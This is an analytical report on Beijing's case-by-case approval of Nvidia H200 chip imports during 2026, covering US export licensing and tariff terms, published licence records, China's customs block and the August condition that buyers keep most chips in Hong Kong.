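# Beijing's case-by-case approval of Nvidia H200 imports and the Hong Kong condition

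## What is the H200, and whose permission does a Chinese buyer need?

The H200 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in March 2024. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to build and run AI models. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to selected Chinese companies, which earlier export controls had prevented. The Chinese government then kept the chips out for most of 2026. In August it began letting in small batches, purchase by purchase, but it reportedly wanted buyers to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland (China without Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan). Regulators offered Hong Kong instead, which is outside the mainland's customs border, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which is based largely on Financial Times reporting.

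Outsiders know much more about the American terms than about the Chinese ones. Washington published its rule, and in November 2026 a congressional committee released part of the licensing file. Most of what is known about Beijing's terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### The chip

Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory, which the processor can read at 4.8 terabytes per second. The chip draws up to 700 watts, or 600 in a version for air-cooled racks.

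The memory figures matter because an AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that the chip has to keep in nearby memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which barely fits on a single H200.

To train a model, engineers run large amounts of data through many linked chips for weeks or months, and the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. A language model usually writes its answer one fragment at a time, and in the simplest design the chip rereads all the parameters for each fragment. At 4.8 terabytes per second, the chip can read 140 gigabytes of parameters about 34 times a second, so it can write at most about 34 fragments of any one answer per second, however fast it does the arithmetic. Operators compensate by serving many users each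 time the chip reads the parameters.

The H200 is better at inference than the H100, an older chip from Nvidia's same Hopper generation. Both have the same processor die. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, attributes the difference to memory, since the H200 has six stacks of a newer type and the H100 has five.

US officials compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, but only for calculations that skip zeros, which the US formula doesn't count. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's chart pack, lists a TPP of about 2,400 for the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed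 to fit under earlier US limits. The H200's score is between six and seven times as high.

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest AI hardware. In January 2026, Reuters called it Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, in a story that The Standard ran in Hong Kong as *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. Nvidia's most powerful chips then came from the newer Blackwell generation, led by the B300, which has two processor dies to the H200's one. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had shipped Vera Rubin NVL72, the platform that follows Blackwell.

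Quantity can make up for some of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and that developers need more for research and for serving customers. The number of chips licensed therefore deserves as much attention as the chip itself. In Carnegie's view, it matters whether the United States sells China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million.

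### Two permissions

A Chinese company that wants H200s needs approval from two governments. The US Commerce Department must grant the seller an export licence, which names the buyer and sets a maximum number of chips. Beijing must approve the buyer's import. The press often calls this approval an import licence, though the reports describe a less formal decision on each purchase.

A Chinese buyer needs permission from both Washington and Beijing. In January 2026, LexisNexis carried a Reuters report that Washington had cleared the sales but Chinese authorities had the final say on whether the chips came in. That month, Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that Washington was about to license. After Washington issued a first licence in February, for "small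 amounts" of H200s, Nvidia told one Chinese company that it could place orders. A source at the company told Reuters, in *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs*, that they did not know whether Beijing had given final approval.

Several Chinese bodies are involved, and it is hard to tell from outside how they divide the work. Press reports say the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, decides on each purchase. Reuters has asked the industry and commerce ministries about the approvals. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has raised security concerns, questioning whether Nvidia's optional software for checking a chip's location amounts to a backdoor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. Customs officers control the border, and in January 2026 they stopped the H200 from entering.

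### What Washington asks

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. He added that Xi Jinping, China's president, had responded favourably to the news, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Nvidia and its rival AMD had made a similar deal in August 2025, when they agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from sales of weaker chips to China.

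Collecting the money took some ingenuity, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The solution was to charge the chips on their way into the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment could go straight from there to China. Instead it takes a detour:

- Nvidia first brings the chips into the United States, because the January 2026 licensing rule requires a US laboratory to test them before export.
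- On entry they incur a duty of 25% of their value. Trump imposed it on 14 January 2026 in a proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).
- The chips then leave for China, and the importer gets nothing back. US customs often refunds duty on goods that leave the country again (a "drawback"), but the proclamation excludes this.

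The duty applies to a narrow class of chips. One of its two technical bands covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls inside this band, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The H100 has the same processor but slower memory, so it falls outside it. Chips for large American data centres, research in the United States, start-ups or the public sector are exempt, so in practice the duty falls on chips going abroad (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*).

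The whole shipment has to pass through the United States, even though the laboratory may test only a sample of each batch. The easier licensing terms apply only to exports from the United States, and chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan, or from anywhere else, still face the old presumption of denial. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the laboratory stop exists so that the United States can collect its 25% tariff.

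The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, set out the licensing rule in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. It now decides case by case, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, narrowly qualifies with a TPP of roughly 20,900. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, argued in a BIS press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

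To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the exports won't delay any existing or new US order for the company's advanced chips, and that producing the exported chips won't take factory capacity away from chips for US users.

The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of what the company has shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States since it went on sale. The cap is measured in processing performance, but every H200 of a given specification scores the same, so at most one can go to China or Macau for every two shipped to US customers. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States. That would put the cap at about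 1 million, and Tang and Tran likewise mention an estimate of just under 1 million. Lawyers may still disagree about what the cap limits. Covington reads it as a limit on exports under each licence, in which case several licences together could exceed 50%, but the preamble to the rule applies it to aggregate shipments of the product.

The remaining tests concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no party to the deal is on the Entity List, the US government's main export blacklist. The buyer must screen its own customers so that no barred organisation uses the chips remotely over a network. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and six other countries, and a description of the site's physical security. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to pass a model trained on the chips to any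 user the licence does not cover.

Tang and Tran think it is very hard to verify how well this works once the chips are in China. They write that a buyer can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide the real user.

A Chinese company needs an American licence even if it moves the chips to Hong Kong. According to The Next Web, a clarification of 31 May 2026 applies the licence requirement to firms headquartered in China wherever they operate.

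### What the licence records show

In July 2026, Kessler told lawmakers that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the 2018 export control law to publish such records. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), gives round figures of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved.

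A BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 lists approvals for 879,868 chips in 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that companies had requested since December 2025. These exact figures come from J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), a story on a local American site with the byline "Automated Staff Reporter". They agree with the committee's round numbers.

Both totals include AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200, so the number of H200s is lower than 879,868 and below the estimated cap of about a million. The requests were more than three times that estimate, so BIS could not have granted them all under its own rule unless AMD's share was very large.

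The committee singled out four buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

It chose these four because they are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. In *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, former US official Chris McGuire called the share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review.

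The BIS rule weakens that criticism somewhat, because it relies on the Entity List and its own definitions of military users, not on the Pentagon's list. A company on the Pentagon's list can therefore still qualify under the rule. The Pentagon also listed some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. McGuire also spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". Kessler testified in July that shipments had begun but were "very few", and Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

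The records also give an idea of Chinese demand. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement and before BIS had written its rule, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. By May, the whole Tencent group had approval for about a third as many chips, including AMD's.

### 75,000 or 100,000?

News reports disagree about how many H200s each Chinese company may buy. Bloomberg put the limit at 75,000 in March 2026. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 each. They could buy from Nvidia or through intermediaries such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to a summary of the report by TrendForce, a market research firm. In August the Financial Times gave the US limit as 100,000 per company. The Next Web noted the discrepancy at the time and found no source that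 documented a change.

The House committee's figures fit the lower number better. Alibaba's approval is for exactly 75,000. The total of 880,000 also fits, because ten firms at 75,000 each would make 750,000, and AMD's licences and a few smaller buyers could plausibly account for the other 130,000.

Tencent's total of 150,000 most likely adds up separate licences, each within the limit. It includes subsidiaries, may include AMD chips, and is exactly twice 75,000. The Financial Times's figure of 100,000 might likewise combine one company's 75,000 H200s with a separate licence for 25,000 AMD chips. This is a guess, because none of the four totals that the committee highlighted is 100,000.

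Another possibility is that BIS raised the ceiling later. Its summary stops on 11 May and the Financial Times wrote in August, so the bureau had about three months in which it could have issued larger licences or amended the old ones. The November release covers nothing after May, so it does not settle this, but there is no positive evidence of a change. It is safest to treat 75,000 as the ceiling up to 11 May 2026, and 100,000 as a figure whose only source is the Financial Times.

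For the events of August the difference hardly mattered. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by then, far below either ceiling.

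## How did Beijing hold the chips back from January to July 2026?

In the week of 12 January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents, who clear goods at the border, that H200s could not enter the country. Reuters reported this on 14 January, citing three people briefed on the matter, and The Standard in Hong Kong ran the story as *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. On 13 January, officials also called Chinese technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. BIS announced its new licensing policy in Washington the same day.

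One of Reuters' sources said the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", though this might change. The authorities gave no reasons and didn't say whether the measure was formal or temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it covered existing orders or only new ones. It was also unclear what counted as necessary. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Beijing would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities. One of Reuters' sources also mentioned exemptions for research.

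Sources told Reuters in December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or some $54 billion in total. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The Financial Times gave a lower figure, reporting that Nvidia expected more than a million orders from China. Two million was about twice the estimated US cap, so many of these orders would have gone unfilled even if Beijing had approved every import.

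The customs block probably stopped no licensed H200s at first, because Nvidia's first known US licence came only in February. But the Financial Times reported on 16 January that makers of H200 parts had paused production because of the block, according to a Reuters summary on LexisNexis. They had been working around the clock to prepare for shipments as early as March.

Chinese companies had already experienced this with the weaker H20. Trump banned its export in 2025 and then allowed it again, but from about August of that year Beijing blocked the sales in practice.

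### 400,000 chips cleared, no orders

Two weeks after the customs block, Beijing partly relented. On 28 January, Reuters, citing four people, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were waiting for later rounds. One of the four said the approvals came while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China. In March, Reuters described these approvals as preliminary and added the AI start-up DeepSeek to the list.

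Beijing's allowance was large compared with the US licences. With one licence each, at 75,000 chips per licence, the three companies could have bought 225,000 in total. Tencent's 150,000 suggests that some buyers held more than one licence, but it's doubtful that the three could have used the whole allowance.

A fifth source told Reuters that customers were not turning the approvals into purchase orders because the terms were too restrictive, The Standard reported. This seems inconsistent with the two million chips already on order, a figure repeated in the same story. The earlier orders were probably closer to reservations than to binding contracts.

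Reuters did not list the terms the source objected to, and the other sources said Beijing was still deciding on its conditions. At $27,000 each, 400,000 H200s would cost about $10.8 billion. The undecided conditions alone were a reason to wait, because a company that ordered in January would have committed its share of that money before knowing what it had to do in return.

Reuters had reported that officials were considering making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips as a condition of buying H200s. It did not give the ratio, and there is no report from these months that Beijing adopted the idea.

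The burden of such a quota would depend heavily on whether officials counted chips or computing power. Reuters put Huawei's products roughly level with the H20, which has about a sixth of the H200's performance. At a hypothetical ratio of one to one, a buyer of 10,000 H200s would need 10,000 domestic chips if officials counted chips, which would add about a sixth to its computing power. It would need about 60,000 if they counted computing power.

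Software would add a further cost. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips on its CUDA platform and for Huawei's on a different one, CANN. Angela Wang and Isabella Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discuss the expense of moving work between the two in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate about the H200. A company with both kinds of chip has to maintain its programs for both or split its work between them. Many large buyers faced some of this cost anyway, because Beijing was already steering them towards Huawei and Cambricon, as the German think tank MERICS noted in *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

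The other obstacle was in Washington. The January rule sends licence applications to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce. On 3 February the Financial Times reported that Commerce had finished its analysis but that the State Department wanted tougher restrictions. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, Chinese customers were holding off until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions.

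So at the start of February, a Chinese buyer had conditional approval from Beijing but not the conditions themselves, and was still waiting for an answer from Washington. On 24 February, a member of Congress asked David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, whether any H200s had been sold to Chinese customers. "My understanding is that none so far," Peters replied. *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Firstpost, attributes the delay to guardrails built into the process.

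### March: approvals and a false arrival

In mid-March the sales looked set to go ahead. Huang announced on 17 March that Nvidia had licences for many customers in China, had received purchase orders and was restarting production. A source told Freifeld and colleagues that Beijing had now also licensed many buyers, though the Chinese company source in the same report was not sure.

Two further reports suggested that shipments were under way. On Tencent's earnings call, its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that "higher-end imported GPUs are now becoming available again" (the H200 is a GPU). The consultancy Trivium China took this as confirmation that H200s were entering the country, in *Tencent signals purchases of Nvidia H200s* (2026). On 24 March the regulatory news service MLex reported in *China clears Nvidia H200 shipments for Alibaba, Tencent as policy eases* (2026) that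 about 300,000 H200s had reached China's border and were going through customs, with Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek among the buyers.

The MLex report is almost certainly wrong about the chips' location. A shipment of that size would have been worth about $8 billion and incurred some $2 billion in US duty, so the Commerce Department could hardly have missed it. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee on 22 April that no H200s had been sold to Chinese companies. In May, three people told Reuters that there had been no deliveries, and BIS's summary listed its approved licences as not shipped. MLex may have mistaken orders or allocations for deliveries. Mitchell's remark fits the other evidence better, because a chip can become available to order long before it arrives.

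### April and May: each side blames the other

Lutnick told the senators that China's central government had not yet let its companies buy the chips because it wanted to protect domestic industry. But Reuters' sources said that disagreements over the terms of sale in both countries had held up shipments, according to Devdiscourse's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*.

The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, then published a rebuttal by its reporter Ni Hao, *英伟达H200芯片尚未交付,美商务部长“甩锅”中方* (Ni, 2026), which accused Lutnick of shifting the blame onto China. Ni cited the same disagreement over terms and added that Washington kept changing its policy on chip exports, leaving Chinese companies very uncertain. This is a rather narrow defence of Beijing, because Ni disputed Lutnick's explanation but did not claim that Beijing had let the companies buy, and left out both the customs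 block and the January meetings.

American legislators had trouble getting figures too. In early May, Senator Chris Coons wrote to Lutnick to ask how many H200s the Commerce Department had licensed and how many had shipped by 30 April, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026).

On 14 May, during Trump's state visit to Beijing, Reuters reported that no chips had reached the ten or so Chinese companies that Washington had cleared. Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) carries the fullest version of the report. One source said that the Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing and that changes on the American side had partly triggered the shift, but could not say exactly what had changed. Another source described growing pressure in Beijing to block the orders or vet them tightly.

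This leaves the March approvals in doubt. Beijing may have given them and then told companies not to use them, which fits the talk of a shift. Or they may have been no firmer than January's, in which case Huang announced a clearance that the buyers did not yet have. The evidence is too thin to tell which happened, but either way a company could hold an approval from Beijing and still not feel free to order.

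Huang had joined Trump's delegation late, and hopes rose that the summit would lead Beijing to release the chips, but it did not. On the way home, Trump told reporters that the H200 had come up and that China had not yet approved purchases, according to Jain's *Trump Says China Has Not Approved NVDA H200 Chip Purchases Yet* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A week later Nvidia was still unsure whether it would sell any H200s in China, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026).

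### July: "very few"

On 14 July, Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first official confirmation that any chips had shipped, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bureau's budget. The prepared statement does not mention the H200 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). In answer to questions, Kessler said "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" and described the number as "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

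Kessler gave no figure. The South China Morning Post article *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as referring to "H200s and equivalents", so the count may include AMD's chips. It also reports the count as a total for mainland China and Hong Kong together, so some or all of the chips may not have crossed the mainland border, which matters because of what Beijing would ask for in August.

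If Reuters' sources were right in May, the first shipments left between 14 May and 14 July. Meanwhile, the United States approved more buyers. On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive permission to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. The Information reported that month that Beijing planned to let some of the largest AI companies buy a small number of H200s.

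### How much of the delay was Beijing's?

Responsibility for the delay can't be divided exactly between Beijing and Washington, because for part of the time either government's refusal would have been enough to stop the chips. In January, Washington had not yet licensed any, so none would have arrived even if Beijing had dropped its customs block. If Washington had issued licences on the first day, Chinese customs would still have stopped the chips at the border.

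Beijing's role is clearest in the nine weeks from 11 May to 14 July, about a third of the six months after the January block. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips, including AMD's, by 11 May, but almost none had shipped by 14 July. A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation, since Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. Beijing was mostly, but not solely, responsible for the delay. Licensed chips still had to meet American requirements such as the laboratory test, and one Reuters source attributed part of the Chinese pullback to changes on the US side.

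From January until Nvidia received its first licence in February, the American licensing process alone was enough to prevent any deliveries. Beijing added to the delay less directly, through the pause in production and the unsettled conditions that discouraged orders.

Responsibility for the delay is hardest to divide between Washington and Beijing for the period from late February to early May. Washington was issuing licences, but the BIS summary gives a running total and doesn't show how many it had granted by, say, the end of March. Lutnick and Trump had an interest in blaming Beijing, and the Global Times had an interest in blaming Washington. Reuters' unnamed sources blamed both, and their account fits the dates best. Responsibility seems to have shifted from Washington to Beijing during the spring as the licences accumulated.

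### What the ministries said in public

Chinese officials took questions about the H200 several times in these months and said almost nothing. Ni writes that on 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's announcement, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had always favoured mutual benefit through cooperation with the United States.

On 15 January, the day after Reuters reported the customs block, Agence France-Presse (AFP) asked the Foreign Ministry about Trump's plan to take 25% of H200 sales. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China "has made clear its position more than once" on chip exports and tariffs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026*). On 29 January, AFP asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun to confirm that China had approved purchases of the chip. Guo said the ministry had already responded multiple times and added, "For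 anything specific, I'd refer you to competent authorities" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026*).

It was never clear who those authorities were. The customs administration, the industry ministry and the NDRC did not answer Reuters when it reported the block, and the industry and commerce ministries did not answer when it reported the January approvals. In March the Chinese embassy in Washington told Freifeld and colleagues that it was "not aware of the specifics" and again pointed to the competent authorities. The commerce ministry, an obvious candidate, responded to the reported purchases by saying it was "not aware of the situation". That reply is recorded in an undated headline on the financial news feed Newsquawk, *China's Commerce Ministry, on reports of NVIDIA (NVDA) H200 purchases*, probably from around 19 March.

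The commerce ministry was more willing to discuss American rules. On 4 June its spokesperson, He Yongqian, responded at a press conference to a US move to close what Washington called loopholes in its chip controls (Huang and Xie, 2026, *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"*, Xinhua). None of the public replies on the H200 confirmed or denied the customs block, the January clearance or any condition on buyers.

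### Control without a published rule

Beijing used three tools, each at a different stage of a purchase. Private guidance discouraged companies from ordering. Conditional approval let a named company go ahead, but only on terms that officials could still change. If a company ordered anyway, customs could refuse the chips at the border.

Guidance was probably the most effective of these measures. Reuters reported that companies with American licences pulled back in May after hearing from Beijing, and it did not mention customs turning away any shipments. To an outsider, a withdrawal like this can look like the buyer's commercial decision, and it leaves no refused application for a reporter to ask about.

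No Chinese ministry is known to have published a rule on H200 imports between January and July. The closest thing to one is a pair of State Council regulations on supply-chain security. One of Reuters' sources said in May that these had prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology and closer scrutiny of the H200 orders. But Reuters described the regulations as general and did not report that either set terms for buying the chip.

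This left companies with no text explaining what made a purchase "necessary" and no published limit to plan around. It also allowed Beijing's officials to let in one company's batch without repealing anything or having to give the next company the same treatment.

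## What did Beijing allow in August 2026, and on what conditions?

On 8 July 2026 Qianer Liu of The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s. Sophia's summary for Reuters, *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*, said officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in recent weeks that they might soon receive permission. The companies were to use the H200s for training and favour Chinese chips for inference. Officials were still working out the total, which might be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested earlier in the year.

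The next day, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), a South China Morning Post story, backed up part of this. It cited the newspaper's own source, who confirmed that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of the chips. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that it favoured cooperation.

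Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) advised readers not to treat the plan as final until money and chips changed hands. This caution was sensible because Nvidia's chief executive had announced a clearance in March, but no chips followed.

This time some chips arrived. On 18 August the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. It said a few other Chinese technology groups could soon get approval for shipments of similar size (Tanna, 2026, *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports*). Most of the 20,000 chips probably arrived after 14 July, when the head of BIS told Congress that "very few" had shipped.

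The Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the Washington-licensed H200s outside the mainland, and that regulators had told them they could use the chips in Hong Kong. This condition is missing from the accounts of the July plan.

### Who may buy

Beijing has not published a list of eligible buyers. The July reports name Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, apparently as examples, and the August report adds Tencent. All four had appeared in the reports of preliminary approvals between January and March, so the group of favoured companies seems to have changed little during the year. By August two of the four had chips. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, may have been among the "few other" groups still waiting.

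Officials had considered different conditions in January. Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) described a plan to allow purchases for select commercial uses but bar the chip from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. Within about a week, according to The Information, officials asked companies to suspend their purchase plans and then limited approvals to special circumstances such as university research.

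By August, officials had evidently dropped the university test or were applying it very loosely, since ByteDance and Tencent are companies building commercial models. The exclusions that Bloomberg described may still apply. All the buyers named so far are private companies, which is consistent with a ban on sales to state-owned enterprises, but the July and August reports do not mention such a ban. It would matter a good deal, because China's state-owned telecoms operators also run large cloud businesses.

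Under the July plan, a company also had to tell officials how many chips it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Feng adds that the company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. This puts the burden of proof on the buyer and gives officials a detailed picture of where domestic chips fall short, from the companies that know most about the shortcomings.

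### How many

A batch of 10,000 H200s is enough for 1,250 eight-chip servers. At the roughly $27,000 per chip that Reuters reported in December, it would cost around $270 million. It is 10% of what Washington lets one company buy if the US ceiling is 100,000 chips, or about 13% if the ceiling is 75,000.

Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, according to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026), the Indian newspaper Business Standard's account of the Financial Times report. Supply therefore did not set the size of the batches. Two quite different companies received the same round number, which suggests that officials set a standard allotment rather than granting what each company could justify.

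The maximum of 200,000 chips reported in July would allow each company more than one batch of 10,000. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May, so one batch each would bring 100,000 chips into the mainland, about half the maximum. Beijing may have planned a second round or larger batches for some companies, or it may never have expected to reach 200,000. No report explains how the total relates to the batches.

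Even 200,000 chips would have been a modest supply. The Straits Times notes that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors. Beijing also appears to have decided to allow fewer chips than it had planned in the winter. If 200,000 was less than half of what the companies had asked for, they had asked for more than 400,000, about the number Beijing had provisionally cleared for three of them in January.

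It is less clear whether the total of 200,000 included chips bound for Hong Kong. If it did, and most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, fewer than 100,000 could go to the mainland. If it covered only the mainland, any chips bought for Hong Kong would be additional. The August wording fits a mainland total better, because the Financial Times measured "most" against a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company, or about a million for ten companies. Beijing would have little reason to tell companies where to keep most of a million chips if they could buy only 200,000 between them. But Beijing may also have changed its plan between July and August.

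### What the chips are for

According to Trivium's account of the July report, the chips were "for training only", with Chinese processors doing the inference. Reuters used weaker wording in November, reporting that Beijing wanted firms to "prioritise" Chinese processors for inference (republished by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

Under a strict training-only rule, an H200 that finished a training run would sit idle until the next one, even if the company was short of chips to serve its users. If officials asked only for priority, the company could run inference on the H200 once its domestic chips were all in use. Both versions come from the same report, and "training only" is Trivium's paraphrase, so the stricter reading may overstate the condition.

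Trivium quotes The Information on a further limit, which most other summaries leave out. The H200s were to process "public data, not sensitive data such as Chinese customer information." Most of the text used to train a large language model comes from public web pages, books and code, so the restriction would not affect the main part of training. It would affect later work that uses records of users' conversations. It would also probably stop ByteDance from using H200s to train its video recommendation systems, because those learn from what people watch.

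This restriction makes the training rule stricter than it appears. Users often type private information into chatbots, so a company that kept customer data off its H200s could hardly use them to run a public chatbot, even if officials only asked it to give domestic chips priority.

Officials would probably struggle to enforce either limit, because an operator can switch a server from training to inference by loading different software. None of the reports mentions inspections, compulsory records or penalties. But case-by-case approval gives officials some leverage, since they can ask how a company used its first 10,000 chips before approving more.

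There is also no direct evidence that the July limits applied to the chips that arrived in August. Goel writes that regulators eased the restrictions so that leading developers could continue training advanced models, and that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference while most still rely on Nvidia for training. This is consistent with a training rule, but it does not establish that ByteDance and Tencent had to accept one.

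### Following a purchase through approval

Taken together, the July and August reports allow a rough reconstruction of a purchase:

1. The company tells officials how many H200s it wants, what for, and why Chinese chips are not good enough.
2. The NDRC decides on that purchase.
3. The company orders from Nvidia, or from a seller such as Lenovo that builds the chips into servers.
4. After the US laboratory test and duty, the chips travel to Hong Kong or to the mainland, where customs officers have to let them in.

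The sequence is partly guesswork. A company may well place its order before applying to the NDRC, and nobody has reported which official receives the company's explanation.

In the week before the Financial Times report, Lenovo and some other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could again order products containing H200s, according to a single source cited in the Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*. The article adds that these partners combine Nvidia's chips with central processors and networking equipment into AI servers, which they sell.

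Goel writes that each purchase would still need separate approval from the NDRC after Lenovo's notice. Lenovo could therefore take orders for the servers, but it could not promise customers delivery on the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had received their chips "in recent weeks", so they had probably ordered them before Lenovo sent out the notice.

Accounts differ on which purchases need NDRC approval. Goel mentions it only for the new orders through Lenovo and similar sellers. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) applies the requirement to all server orders. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* applies it to every purchase and attributes the long blockade before the shipments to it. That explanation is doubtful because reports from January attributed the block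 mainly to customs authorities and unnamed officials. The NDRC may have become the deciding body only later.

The reports do not mention an application form, a deadline, or any document that customs officers check against a shipment. They also do not make clear whether a mainland company needs NDRC approval for chips it intends to keep in Hong Kong. TechRepublic's wording implies that it does, but this is weak evidence. The question is important because mainland customs cannot stop a chip that never crosses the mainland border, so the NDRC's decision on the purchase would be Beijing's main formal check on those chips.

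### What basis does Chinese law give?

The reported NDRC approval does not look much like China's legal procedure for restricting imports. The Foreign Trade Law has long allowed the state to limit imports on several grounds, including national security and the need to build up a particular domestic industry. Either ground would suit the H200. According to The Straits Times, Beijing has cited cybersecurity risks and has also worried that a flood of American processors would hold back Chinese chipmakers.

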